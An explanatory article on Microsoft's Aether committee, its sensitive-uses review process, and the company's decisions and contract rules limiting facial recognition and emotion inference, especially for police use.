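# Microsoft's Aether committee, its sensitive-uses reviews and the company's facial recognition decisions

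## How the sensitive-uses review works

Aether (AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research) is an internal Microsoft committee that advises the company's leaders on the ethics of artificial intelligence. In 2017 one of its working groups proposed what became the sensitive-uses review, a procedure for AI projects that could seriously harm people. Before such a project goes ahead, employees have to send it to specialists inside the company, who can approve it, attach conditions or advise against it. A separate department, the Office of Responsible AI, took over the review in 2019 and still runs it. Microsoft has said publicly that the review led it to turn down a California police department that wanted facial recognition.

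Nearly all the public detail about the procedure comes from Microsoft or from people who built it, and their accounts do not always agree. They describe how the company intends to handle cases, which is not quite the same as how it handles them in practice.

### The Aether committee

Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded Aether in 2016, according to the *Aether Committee* page on Horvitz's website. Horvitz has chaired the committee. Microsoft has given two founding dates. *Our approach to responsible AI*, an overview from 2020, gives 2016, while a timeline in the *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) and Microsoft's news site give 2017. Horvitz calls 2017 the committee's first year, so the most likely explanation is that the founders set it up in 2016 and its work began in earnest the year after.

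In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it, and within days users had it repeating hate speech. In *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*, the trade magazine IT Pro traced the company's present AI policies to that failure and to an article that chief executive Satya Nadella published about three months later.

Aether's members come from research, engineering, law, policy and sales, and when IT Pro's article was published they included someone from the Office of the Chief Economist. Microsoft describes them as people from across the company and mentions no outside members. Much of the work happens in six working groups, which Microsoft's booklet *Putting principles into practice* lists as bias and fairness, engineering practices, human-AI interaction, the explanation of AI recommendations, safety and robustness,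 and sensitive uses. Some groups also built software, such as Fairlearn, a toolkit for checking models for unfair results.

IT Pro described the committee as a non-binding advisory body with no power to make or enforce policy, and Microsoft also describes its role as advisory in its own documents. The Senior Leadership Team, the company's top executives, makes the final decision on the most sensitive and novel cases, according to a Microsoft training unit on its governance.

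### What counts as a sensitive use

The sensitive-uses working group wrote the criteria in 2017, and according to Horvitz they have hardly changed since. A project needs a review if it meets any one of the three criteria. The examples come from Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026).

- **Legal status or life opportunities.** The system could have a consequential effect on someone's legal position or access to things like credit, work or housing. Example: software that sets priorities for access to healthcare services.
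- **Injury.** The system could cause significant physical or psychological harm. Example: a safety alert system in an industrial workplace.
- **Human rights.** The system could restrict or undermine someone's rights. Example: computer vision in public spaces, which could restrict the right to assemble.

According to Horvitz's page, legal status includes whether the authorities recognise a person as a minor, a guardian, a citizen or someone with a disability. The rights include privacy, free movement, free expression and equal protection under criminal law.

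All three criteria apply to foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so a harmless stated purpose is not enough to avoid a review. For example, a project to sell cameras that count visitors to a city square meets the third criterion if a buyer could foreseeably use them to monitor a demonstration.

The wording varies between documents, and the differences matter in borderline cases. Horvitz's version requires a "significant probability" of harm, while the 2026 report requires only that foreseeable use or misuse could have the effect. An older version, still in Microsoft's training material, defines the first criterion as the direct denial of consequential services. Read strictly, that would exclude a system that gives someone a loan on worse terms, which Horvitz's version covers.

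Meeting a criterion triggers a review but doesn't imply that the project is bad. Microsoft has released many products that met at least one criterion.

### The path of a case

Microsoft's training module *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes the process. An employee who thinks a project meets a criterion, such as a salesperson with a customer's request or an engineer on an internal product, reports it through a central submission tool. The tool sends the report to the local Responsible AI Champ, an employee who advises colleagues on the company's AI rules on top of a full-time job. Microsoft says explicitly that champs should inform decision-makers, not police them.

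The champ gathers the facts with the Office of Responsible AI and the project team, and works through a guided assessment of how the system would affect individuals and society. The next step is a search of past cases, which determines how much scrutiny the project gets. Natasha Crampton, the head of the office, explained in a post for Microsoft (2021) that the reviewers deliberate when they have no precedent to draw on. A familiar kind of request can be settled with earlier guidance, which saves work and gives early decisions influence over later ones.

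A case that has no precedent or needs more expertise goes to the sensitive-uses working group, whose members come from several fields. They review the case in depth, compare it with earlier ones and draft guidance for the product team and the company as a whole. When Aether ran the review, the group then took its hardest and newest cases to the full committee, which discussed them and refined the advice. If questions remained, the committee gave the Senior Leadership Team a summary of the case and, often, several options with their trade-offs.

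A review can end in approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. Microsoft describes refusal mildly in its training module, saying reviewers "advised" teams not to proceed because the company could not deliver the project in line with its principles. In 2021, Crampton wrote more directly of "declining opportunities to build and deploy specific AI applications". Owen Larter of Microsoft similarly told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that when a project meets one of the three triggers, the governance team reviews whether the company can go ahead with it at all.

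Conditions can be technical, but they can also change a project's scope or require training for its users. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the review of Smart Impression, a feature that drafts the summary section of a radiology report. The main worry was that a draft would not match the radiologist's findings. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the product team left the feature off until a radiologist asks for it and blocked any draft from entering a patient's record without the radiologist's sign-off. The team also added a channel for complaints and documented the tool's limits. Microsoft says such requirements often go beyond its general AI rules.

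### A police and prison case

The fullest public account of a single review is in Microsoft's training module. Microsoft presents the example as a real case but does not name the customer or give the year, so outsiders cannot check it against other records.

A law enforcement agency asked Microsoft for a face recognition system to add to its existing ways of verifying identity. The agency wanted to use it to check drivers' identities during traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and confirm prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. A Microsoft employee submitted all three uses through the central tool. The local champ assessed the risks with the Office of Responsible AI, the account teams and the customer, and they concluded that all three involved a sensitive use. The proposals then went to Aether's working group, which considered each one separately.

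The group turned down the use of facial recognition in traffic stops because it judged that neither the technology nor the institutions around it were mature enough to limit the harm when the system misidentified someone. In the module, Microsoft adds that identifying people in uncontrolled environments can lead to wrongful arrests, and that studies have found AI is more likely to misidentify women and minorities, who could then be detained more often.

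The review allowed Microsoft to help design and build a proof of concept for the prison uses, provided that humans kept appropriate control and that the customer and Microsoft could report problems to each other. The customer also had to train the staff who would work with the system and come back to Microsoft before extending it to other uses.

The module first describes the agency's request as checking drivers' identities. That sounds like face verification, which compares one face with one stored face to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. But the group rejected a search for "persons of interest", which sounds like face identification, the comparison of one face with many. Identification is much more intrusive, and the module does not explain how checking identities became a search for persons of interest. The outcome is also less clear-cut than a refusal. Microsoft decided not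 to support the traffic-stop use and explained its concerns, and by its account the customer then "decided not to pursue that scenario".

It is also unclear who made the decision. According to the training module, the working group "took separate decisions" on the three uses. The booklet *Putting principles into practice* tells the same story in nearly the same words, but with "we" making the decisions. The difference matters because the group officially only advises, though it may just be loose editing.

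### The 2019 transfer and the Responsible AI Standard

At first Aether advised on sensitive cases as they came up, but nobody was responsible for writing company-wide rules or making sure people followed them. Microsoft therefore created the Office of Responsible AI in 2019, with Aether's help, and Crampton, formerly Aether's chief counsel, came to lead it. (IT Pro dates the office to 2018 but says Crampton led it from July 2019, which is also when Microsoft's count of cases begins.) Crampton described the office to IT Pro as "the governance complement to the advisory function" of the committee.

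The office took over the sensitive-uses review, along with company-wide AI policy, training and Microsoft's work on public policy, while Aether kept its advisory role. The World Economic Forum's *4 lessons on designing responsible, ethical tech* (2021) describes the same division and a third group that helps engineers apply the rules. Since then, Aether has concentrated on new questions, partly through its "Laser" studies, in which experts from several teams spend weeks or months on one emerging technology. Two of these studies examined GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and OpenAI's GPT-4 model months before their general release.

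The review itself seems to have moved gradually from Aether to the office. In both the training module and the booklet, the office handles the cases, but Aether's working group still deliberates on the difficult ones. The booklet dates from the pilot phase of the company's new AI rules, so it shows the arrangement in the office's first years. By the time of the 2024 transparency report, a Sensitive Uses team reviews cases and takes particularly high-impact ones to a Sensitive Uses Panel, whose members know about human rights, social science, privacy and security. The report's chapter on the review does not mention Aether as a stage. Escalation from the working group to the full committee and then to senior leadership is therefore best read as the original design, although Microsoft still teaches it.

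Microsoft created a rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, alongside the office. It issued the first version internally in the fall of 2019 and tried it out with ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams. Some of them found it too open-ended and asked for more concrete requirements. The second version, which Microsoft published in 2022, turns the company's AI principles into numbered goals, each with a list of requirements. Teams have to show, for instance, that a system solves the problem it is meant to solve, that it works about as well for different demographic groups, and that the people overseeing it know when to override it.

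The second version also made the sensitive-uses review part of routine paperwork. Microsoft already expected employees to report sensitive uses, and more than 145,000 employees learned the process in mandatory training in 2020. Under the text that Microsoft released in 2022, every AI system needs an impact assessment early in its development, and questions on the form determine whether the system is a sensitive use. If it is, the team must report it to the Office of Responsible AI and follow the review's requirements. The team must also check for restricted uses, on which the office has set specific limits in advance. It must repeat both checks at least once a year, which should catch products whose uses have changed since release.

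This makes reporting compulsory, but it still relies on the product team to answer the questions honestly and imagine how the product might be misused. Reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts. They belong to the compliance process in the team's own part of the company, so they are a weaker check than the central office would be.

Microsoft added requirements for generative AI in 2023 and rebuilt the Standard over the year before its 2026 report. The new version separates AI that Microsoft develops from outside AI that it deploys. It also divides the rules into core requirements and extra ones for particular situations, such as agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with some autonomy) or emotionally sensitive conversations. The three criteria for a sensitive use stayed the same.

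### Caseload

Microsoft has published figures on the review at irregular intervals, and not always the same ones.

| Source | Period | Cases | Make-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, January 2021 | From July 2019 | Over 200 | Increase from March 2020, during Covid-19 |
| Microsoft, May 2024 | From 2019 | Over 900, including 300 in 2023 | Nearly 70% of the 2023 cases on generative AI |
| Microsoft, 2025 | 2024 | No total | 77% on generative AI |
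| Microsoft, 2026 | From 2019 | Over 1,900, including more than 450 from July 2025 to June 2026 | Over 30% of the 450 on agentic AI |

The first figure is equivalent to about 130 cases a year, so the yearly caseload has more than tripled. Nearly 30% of the most recent cases were custom systems for particular customers, the category the police and prison request would fall into. Healthcare and life sciences made up about a fifth of those.

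The growth in agentic cases suggests that the review's purpose has changed somewhat. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings on a user's behalf, went through the review. Microsoft says Cowork qualified because of its agentic capabilities but does not say which of the three criteria it met. Office scheduling has little in common with uses involving arrests and prisons. Reviewers may be using the process to examine any powerful new capability, which would fit the program's current name, Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies.

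None of the three transparency reports gives the number of refusals or conditional approvals alongside these figures. Microsoft also uses "submissions", "cases" and "reviews" more or less interchangeably, so it is unclear how many incoming reports the office sets aside early because they meet no criterion. All the products that the transparency reports describe going through a sensitive-uses review reached users, including Copilot for Security, Copilot Health, Smart Impression and Cowork. Microsoft has said several times that the review leads it to decline work, but these figures are not enough to calculate a refusal rate.

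## The 2018 principles and the refused requests

Microsoft was turning down AI work on ethical grounds before it had published any rules on facial recognition. In April 2018 Horvitz told a conference at Carnegie Mellon University that the Aether committee "has teeth" and that "significant sales have been cut off", GeekWire reported. He said other sales had gone ahead with written limits on use, including a ban on face recognition. He named no customers, and Microsoft responded to GeekWire's questions with a general statement about the committee's purpose. CIO Dive wrote, in an article it later clarified, that the lost sales were to "potential customers", so Horvitz probably meant deals Microsoft declined rather than contracts it cancelled.

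### From an immigration contract to a call for regulation

Microsoft took a public position on facial recognition after a dispute over its contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which it kept. In January 2018 a company marketing post described the contract and mentioned that the agency could use facial recognition. The post drew little attention until June, when the government was separating migrant children from their families at the southern border. A tweet about the post then spread widely, and some critics asked Microsoft to stop working with ICE altogether.

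Smith replied on July 13 in Microsoft's *Facial recognition technology* (2018). He wrote that ICE used the contract for email, calendars and documents, not for facial recognition. He spent most of the post arguing that elected governments should decide how public agencies use the technology. He reasoned that if one company held back, a competitor could make the sale. He asked Congress to appoint a bipartisan expert commission and listed questions for it to start with, such as whether police use should require human oversight and whether the law should set a minimum level of accuracy.

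In the July post, Smith also wrote that Microsoft was moving more slowly with its facial recognition consulting and contracting, "based in part on input from the Aether Committee", and that this had led it to turn down some customers' requests where it saw greater human rights risks. He did not name the customers or say how many there were. He also conceded that Microsoft had much less control over customers who built their own facial recognition on its general computing services than over projects its consultants worked on.

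### The six principles

On December 6, 2018, Smith gave a speech at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and published a post, *Facial recognition*, that proposed legislation and set out six principles for Microsoft's own work. Microsoft planned to put the principles into practice by the end of March 2019. Some of them commit the company much more firmly than others.

| Principle | What Microsoft promised | Force |
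|---|---|---|
| Transparency | To document and explain what the technology can and cannot do | Binds Microsoft |
| Non-discrimination | To prohibit unlawful discrimination in its terms of service | Binds Microsoft, and customers through their contracts |
| Fairness | To work on technology that "strives to treat all people fairly" | Binds Microsoft to make an effort, with no set result |
| Accountability | To encourage and help customers to keep human control over consequential uses | Customers can decline |
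| Notice and consent | To encourage private-sector customers to give notice and obtain consent | Customers can decline, and it leaves out governments |
| Lawful surveillance | To advocate for legal safeguards, and not to deploy the technology where Microsoft believes it would endanger democratic freedoms | Depends on Microsoft's judgement |

An outsider could check the first two by reading Microsoft's documentation and contracts. The non-discrimination clause forbids only what the law already forbids, but it gives Microsoft contractual grounds to act against a customer who breaks it.

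Only the last principle commits Microsoft to withholding the technology because of what a government might do with it. This principle is also the hardest to hold the company to, since Microsoft decides which situations it covers. In the question session recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Facial Recognition* (2018), Smith said that the principle applied worldwide, and that Microsoft had already refused to license the technology to some governments because it doubted they would respect human rights. He did not mention Aether in the speech or in the accompanying post, so the public cannot learn from either who inside the company makes that judgement.

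### The laws Smith asked for

By December, Smith no longer wanted to wait for a commission. He wanted governments to start passing laws in 2019 and expected US states to move faster than Congress. His proposals covered three problems.

- **Bias.** Companies would have to explain the limits of their systems in plain terms and let independent groups test them for accuracy and unfair bias. Organisations using the technology would need a person to review its results before making decisions that could seriously affect someone's freedom, privacy or safety.
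- **Privacy.** Businesses that identify people by their faces would have to post a conspicuous notice. Anyone who then walked in would count as having consented.
- **Surveillance.** Police could use facial recognition for ongoing surveillance of a specified person in public only with a court order, or in an emergency involving imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Smith mostly wanted the court orders to require probable cause, the traditional standard, with narrow exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people. He based the idea on *Carpenter v. United States*, a June 2018 Supreme Court decision that generally requires police to get a warrant for phone records showing where someone has been. He thought people's faces deserved as much protection as their phones.

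The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has long opposed government use of facial recognition, and its Washington state branch responded within a week. In *The best way to prevent a surveillance state is not to build one* (2018), the branch agreed with Smith about the dangers but rejected his assumption that the technology would spread whatever anyone did. It argued that the public should first decide whether it wants face surveillance at all, and only then how to make it less harmful. Under Smith's consent rule, for example, someone who needs groceries and whose local shops all scan faces "consents" by going shopping.

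### The California police, the foreign capital and the prison

On April 16, 2019 Smith described three specific requests at a Stanford University conference. Claims Journal carried a detailed news report of his remarks.

A California law enforcement agency wanted facial recognition in its officers' cars and body cameras. Smith said officers would scan the face of everyone they stopped and check it against a database of suspects. Microsoft concluded that officers would hold innocent women and minorities for questioning more often than other people, because developers had trained the AI mostly on pictures of white men. It told the agency that "this technology is not your answer".

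Microsoft also declined to put facial recognition on cameras covering the capital of a country that Freedom House, which rates political rights, classed as not free. Smith said the system would have suppressed freedom of assembly there. But the company agreed to supply an American prison, after concluding that the setting was limited and that the technology would make the prison safer.

A Microsoft spokesman refused to name the customers the company had turned down. Without names, outsiders cannot ask the California agency what it requested or whether it bought a similar system elsewhere.

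The California request would probably have been legal under the rules Smith had proposed four months earlier. His court-order rule covered ongoing surveillance of a specified person, such as following a known suspect from camera to camera. A roadside scan happens once, and the police do not know in advance whom they are looking for. The human-review rule might have applied, but it would have allowed the scan as long as someone checked the match before acting on it. Microsoft therefore held itself to a stricter standard in this case than the one it wanted lawmakers to adopt.

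### The credit to the sensitive-uses review

The news report of Smith's talk does not mention Aether or any internal review. But *Governing AI*, a report Microsoft published four years later, in May 2023, says the company judged "through our Sensitive Uses review process" that a California police department's real-time use of facial recognition on body cameras and dashboard cameras was "premature", and turned down the deal.

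Microsoft's stated reasons also changed. In 2019 Smith emphasised biased training data. In 2023 Microsoft pointed to the technical difficulty of recognising faces in uncontrolled surroundings, and said the review had helped it conclude that society needed to discuss the technology and pass laws on it. These reasons are compatible, and both fit what Smith wrote in 2018. But "premature" suggests that Microsoft might accept the same request later, while Smith's reported answer in 2019 sounded more final.

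The 2023 attribution is plausible. Microsoft dates the start of the review program to 2018 in that report, so the program existed, still under Aether, when Smith spoke of a recent refusal. Horvitz's working group had proposed the criteria the year before. Horvitz and Smith also both said in 2018 that the company was losing sales because of Aether's advice. But no public document from the time connects this customer to the review. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that Smith had spoken publicly about the review's part in the decision, and he may well have done so at Stanford without the reporter including it.

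The unnamed law enforcement agency in Microsoft's training module could be the customer behind the California request. Aether's working group called the agency's traffic-stop plan a "premature use case", and Microsoft also used the word "premature" in 2023. Microsoft was willing to support the agency's prison uses. However, the module describes one customer with several requests, while Smith talked about the police agency and the prison separately. The similarities are enough to suspect a single case, but they don't make the module proof of how Microsoft handled the California request.

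### The evidence on accuracy

Smith's reason for refusing depends on the factual claim that facial recognition misidentifies women and minorities more often. The best-known evidence at the time was *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested how accurately three commercial systems classified faces as male or female, using photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries. The systems made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women, with error rates of 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7%, according to MIT News. For lighter-skinned men, no system's error rate exceeded 0.8%. Microsoft's system had the 20.8% error rate, according to The Urban News' *Addressing Gender and Racial Bias in Facial Recognition Technology*. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when the paper came out.

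Microsoft then rebuilt its training data and reported a large improvement, according to HKS Spotlight, a collection of case studies. In January 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini published a follow-up audit, *Actionable Auditing*, in which Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5%. So by the time of Smith's Stanford talk, Microsoft had fixed most of the problem that *Gender Shades* had measured.

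But the audits tested how well systems guess gender, a form of face analysis, while the California police wanted face identification, which matches a face to a photograph of the same person. Whether a system gets a woman's gender right doesn't determine whether it matches her to the right photograph, so an error rate of 20.8% in guessing gender doesn't mean that the system would wrongly flag 20.8% of women at traffic stops. The audits do support Smith's more general point that systems trained on unrepresentative photographs can work much worse for some groups.

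The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tests identification directly. In his December 2018 post, Smith said that Microsoft's algorithms had ranked at or near the top of the 127 in NIST's latest evaluation. The ranking measured overall accuracy, which can hide large differences between groups. It is also weak evidence of how the algorithms would perform on photographs taken at night from a moving body camera. Smith warned at Brookings that a system could do well in the laboratory and badly in the field.

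NIST published its main study of differences between demographic groups in December 2019, eight months after the Stanford talk. When comparing pairs of photographs, many algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. In database searches, African American women had higher rates of false matches. But results varied widely between algorithms, and some of the most accurate showed little difference between groups in these searches.

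To see what such a gap would mean on the road, suppose police scan 10,000 innocent drivers from each of two groups. Assume a search wrongly matches an innocent driver to someone in the suspect database 0.1% of the time for group A and 1% of the time for group B.

- Group A: 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 people wrongly flagged
- Group B: 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 people wrongly flagged

Suppose that police also stop 10 real suspects from each group, and that the system recognises all of them. Half of the matches in group A are then correct, but only 10 out of 110, or about 9%, are correct in group B. An officer who learns to trust the system from its matches in group A will be wrong about most matches in group B.

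These error rates are for a whole search, which involves many comparisons. If the database holds 10,000 faces and the comparisons are independent, keeping the chance of a false match at 0.1% per search requires an error rate of about one in ten million per comparison. Doubling the database roughly doubles the number of innocent people flagged, even with the same algorithm.

Better accuracy would answer much of Smith's 2019 objection. If developers brought group B's rate down to 0.1%, the number of people wrongly flagged would fall from 110 to 20, and the two groups would have equal odds of a false match in each search. But a group that police stopped twice as often would still have twice as many false matches. The police would also still have searched the faces of 20,000 innocent people, most of them probably stopped for something like speeding.

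Better accuracy does not resolve the problem in the case of the foreign capital, because a government that wants to know who attended a protest gains from a system that makes fewer mistakes. Smith acknowledged in July 2018 that the problems went well beyond bias, and critics have gone further. Hartzog, in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, argues that the only appropriate response is a ban, because even harmless-looking uses get people accustomed to the technology and make mass surveillance more likely. If he is right, "premature" was the wrong word for the California request, since no improvement in the technology would have made it acceptable. In 2023, Microsoft wanted laws as well as better technology, and it left open the possibility that the two together would be enough.

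### The June 2020 pledge

The murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer in May 2020 led to mass protests and put pressure on companies that sold technology to the police. In early June IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year. On June 11 Smith announced that Microsoft would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law, grounded in human rights, to govern it. He said the company already did not sell it to them because of the principles it had adopted in 2018.

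By that account the pledge did not end any existing sales, but it replaced case-by-case judgement with a fixed rule, which is easier for outsiders to hold Microsoft to. The company later wrote restrictions on police use into its contract terms. However, the rule did not cover prisons or foreign police forces, and Microsoft later told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that it makes facial recognition available for law enforcement and security uses, subject to safeguards such as the sensitive-uses review.

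The ACLU used the announcement to argue that if even the companies that make facial recognition thought it too dangerous to sell to the police, lawmakers should stop the police from using it. It also told Microsoft to stop promoting state bills that would, in its view, legitimise police use. As in December 2018, Microsoft wanted a law that would let police use the technology under rules, while the ACLU wanted a law to stop them from using it.

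Days later the ACLU released emails showing that Microsoft had tried to sell facial recognition to the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Redmond Channel Partner (2022) noted that the company had done this while publicly claiming to limit police surveillance. The emails dated from 2017 and 2018, when Aether was setting up its review and Smith was calling for regulation. They show that Microsoft was pursuing at least one law enforcement customer while it was turning others away, though they don't contradict the pledge, which came later. Smith had promised only not to sell to police departments, which left it unclear whether a federal agency like the DEA could still become a customer.

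## Limits on Microsoft's face recognition and face analysis products

Microsoft can refuse a police department facial recognition only if the department has to ask for it. Much of Microsoft's facial recognition reached customers through Azure Face, a cloud service that takes a photograph from a developer's software and returns information about the faces in it. On June 21, 2022, Microsoft removed several features from the service and began requiring its approval for others.

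### The June 2022 changes

Microsoft gave existing customers about a year to adjust, while new ones had to follow the rules at once.

| Feature | New customers | Existing customers |
|---|---|---|
| Face identification and verification | Had to apply from June 21, 2022 | Lost access after June 30, 2023 unless Microsoft had approved their use |
| Estimates of emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup | Unavailable from June 21, 2022 | Had to stop using them by June 30, 2023 |
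| Face detection | No application needed | No application needed |

Azure Face had offered emotion estimates since March 2017, according to Microsoft's release notes. The features that stayed available to everyone mostly describe the photograph. They include the position of the face and its landmarks, the angle of the head, blur, exposure, image noise, glasses, and whether something blocks part of the face.

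Microsoft has since softened the withdrawal. In April 2026, Microsoft's *Face detection, attributes, and input data* listed only emotion and gender as "retired". Age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup were "limited", and customers with a "responsible use case" could email the Face team to ask for them. The release notes still listed all seven attributes as retired two months later.

### What Microsoft credits for the changes

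Microsoft attributes its withdrawal of the features mainly to the Responsible AI Standard, its internal rulebook. In the post that introduced the Standard's second version, Microsoft (2022) said the withdrawal was meant to bring Azure Face into line with the Standard, including its requirement that a system be fit for its purpose. It also said that experts inside and outside the company had raised concerns about emotion inference, but it did not name them.

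The sensitive-uses review contributed indirectly to the limits on facial recognition, through its examination of Custom Neural Voice, which makes synthetic copies of people's voices and could help someone impersonate them. Because of that review and other internal checks, Microsoft restricted who could use the voice service, defined acceptable uses in advance, and added technical checks that the speaker had taken part. It then applied similar controls to facial recognition. Neither of the June 2022 announcements mentions a sensitive-uses review of Azure Face itself.

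The announcements don't mention Aether or the Office of Responsible AI. The office was probably involved, since it sets the company's AI rules, and some of the internal experts may have belonged to Aether. But nothing Microsoft published about the changes supports crediting the committee with them.

### The evidence on emotion inference

Microsoft gave three reasons for ending emotion inference: scientists do not agree on a definition of "emotions"; the link between expression and feeling does not generalise across uses, regions and demographic groups; and the technology raises privacy concerns. It also worried that customers could use any of the withdrawn attributes to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services.

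In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed research on how facial expressions relate to anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But how people express an emotion varies substantially between cultures, situations, and even people in the same situation, and similar facial movements can express different emotions.

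These findings support Microsoft's second reason. Software that treats a scowl as anger will miss angry people who don't scowl and wrongly label people who scowl in concentration. Clearer photographs would not fix either mistake. The lack of an agreed definition also makes it hard to say what the correct answer for a photograph is, or to measure how often the software gets it right.

Since the link is better than chance, the features might still suit uses that don't depend on any one person's result, such as measuring how a large audience reacts to a film. Random errors would partly cancel out in the average. But errors from cultural differences are not random, so a comparison of audiences in two countries could be wrong however many people it covered. Microsoft also could not limit a general-purpose service to film audiences. Annette Zimmermann, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told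 VentureBeat that Microsoft may have dropped the features simply because it had no control over how customers used them.

The withdrawal also covered only "open-ended API access", a phrase that Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* advised readers to look at closely. Microsoft had not promised to stop inferring emotions altogether. It said it would carefully analyse every AI system purported to infer them, with guidance on high-impact cases from the sensitive-uses process.

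Microsoft has tightened its restrictions on customers, and its Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct now forbids them to use any of its AI services to infer emotions from faces, movements or speech patterns. The current version, dated April 1, 2025, also covers generative AI, which matters because a general-purpose model can describe someone's mood from a photograph, even though Azure Face no longer offers that feature.

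The code allows customers to detect a smile or a frown, and to estimate an age range but not a specific age. A shop may record that a shopper smiled, for example, but may not use the software to infer that she was happy. This distinction is sensible in principle, but it would be hard to enforce if a shop counted smiles and reported the total as "customer satisfaction".

### The exception for Seeing AI

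Microsoft kept the withdrawn capabilities for what it calls "controlled accessibility scenarios", such as its app Seeing AI, which describes people, text and objects to blind users.

The exception is consistent with the concern about misuse, because a blind person who wants to know who is in the room is not screening job applicants, and Microsoft controls what its own app does. The privacy concern is also weaker if the app only tells its user what sighted people nearby can already see, although the people it describes may not have agreed to be described.

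The exception for the app is harder to reconcile with the scientific reasons. A guess about someone's feelings is no more accurate when the user is blind, and a blind user has fewer ways to notice a mistake. The best defence is that the app is meant to convey how a face looks. Telling the user "she is smiling" does that, but "she is happy" is again a guess about feelings. Microsoft's announcement does not make this distinction or exclude emotion from the exception. The exception is easy to justify for hair, makeup and smiles, but Microsoft has not given the argument it would need to justify it for emotion.

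Outside developers don't have the same freedom, because the 2025 code's ban on emotion inference has no accessibility exception. Another company could not use Microsoft's AI services to add emotion descriptions to a similar app.

### Detection, verification and identification

In its Transparency Note for Azure Face, a guide to the service's abilities and limits, Microsoft distinguishes three functions.

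| Function | Question it answers | Example | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is there a face in this image? | Finding faces in order to blur them | No |
| Verification | Do these two images show the same person? | A bank compares a selfie with a photo ID | Yes |
| Identification | Does this face match anyone in a database? | A door opens for people on an approved list | Yes |

Verification and identification both start by converting a face into a template, a set of numbers that represents it. The software compares templates and gives each pair a score from 0 to 1. If the threshold is 0.5, a pair that scores 0.6 counts as a match. The score is not a probability, so 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the faces belong to the same person.

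Identification searches a set of identities and returns a list of candidates. The set can be large enough to make false matches a serious problem. In 2021 Microsoft previewed a structure that could hold up to 75 million identities, compared with 1 million in its earlier one.

Microsoft does not require approval for face detection because it creates no face template and cannot identify anyone. Detection could still be used for some surveillance. Microsoft says its newest detection model locates eyes and pupils precisely enough for gaze tracking, so a shop could use it to study what its customers look at.

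### How Limited Access works

Microsoft calls its approval system Limited Access. It covers face identification and verification in Azure Face and similar features in some other products, including face identification in a video-analysis service. The steps below come from Microsoft's registration page and its Azure contract terms as of September 2026.

1. **Eligibility.** Only "managed" customers and partners can apply, meaning those who work directly with a Microsoft account team. This shuts out most hobbyists and small firms, whatever they want to build.
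2. **Declaration.** The applicant fills in a form and selects a use from Microsoft's list. The information must be accurate and complete.
3. **Decision.** Microsoft vets the application and decides at its sole discretion. It usually replies within 5 to 10 business days, according to Microsoft's list of common questions.
4. **Set-up.** A customer who creates a new Face resource must also agree not to use it by or for a US police department.
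5. **Use.** The customer may use the service only for the purposes on its form. Microsoft can ask it to confirm that the information is still correct, and the customer then has 10 business days to respond.
6. **Breach.** Microsoft can limit, suspend or end access without notice, to the extent reasonably necessary. A customer who follows the rules but no longer qualifies normally gets 12 months' notice.

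Microsoft relies heavily on what customers tell it, which is the weak point of the Limited Access terms. It can request more information, but customers may be able to answer the periodic checks through a self-certification tool. The terms do not provide for routine inspections.

Approved commercial uses include confirming identity, opening doors without a card, recognising people on shared devices, finding duplicate or blocked accounts, and searching media archives. Fortune (2022) cited Uber's existing use of face recognition to verify that the person driving matches the account on file.

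Public bodies can use the service for most of the same purposes, and for several that businesses cannot. They may use it to search for missing people, identify the dead or victims of crime, and respond to an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may also use it in the prosecution or defence of a suspect whom police have already caught. In that case, a government authority must have specifically authorised the use, the country must have a fair and independent judiciary, and the suspect must not be a minor.

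These lists are much like the Standard's restricted uses, although Microsoft's customer documents don't use that term. They replace some of the case-by-case judgement that Aether's reviewers applied to early requests. A customer whose purpose is listed still has to apply, but nobody has to work out from scratch whether that kind of use is acceptable.

### The present rules on police

Microsoft's 2020 pledge not to sell facial recognition to US police is now a contract term, and Microsoft has added other limits.

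| Rule | Where it applies | Date |
|---|---|---|
| No use by or for "a police department in the United States" | Azure facial recognition services | Pledge from June 2020; in the contract as of September 2026 |
| No facial recognition by or for US state or local police | All Microsoft AI services that the code covers, including generative AI | Code of April 2025 |
| No real-time facial recognition on mobile police cameras in uncontrolled settings, anywhere in the world | The same services | In the Azure OpenAI terms from May 2024; code of April 2025 |
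| No ongoing surveillance or real-time identification without the person's valid consent | The same services, for all customers | Code of April 2025 |

Breaking the contract's rule on police use can lead to immediate suspension. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* lists no amendment to that rule in the year to November 15, 2026.

The ban on mobile cameras closely matches the request that Microsoft turned down in California. Microsoft gives the example of officers on patrol using body-worn or dashboard cameras to look for people in "a database of suspects or prior inmates". It called the California customer's planned use "premature", and it now bars all police forces from such use through these services. Microsoft doesn't say that the California case led to the rule.

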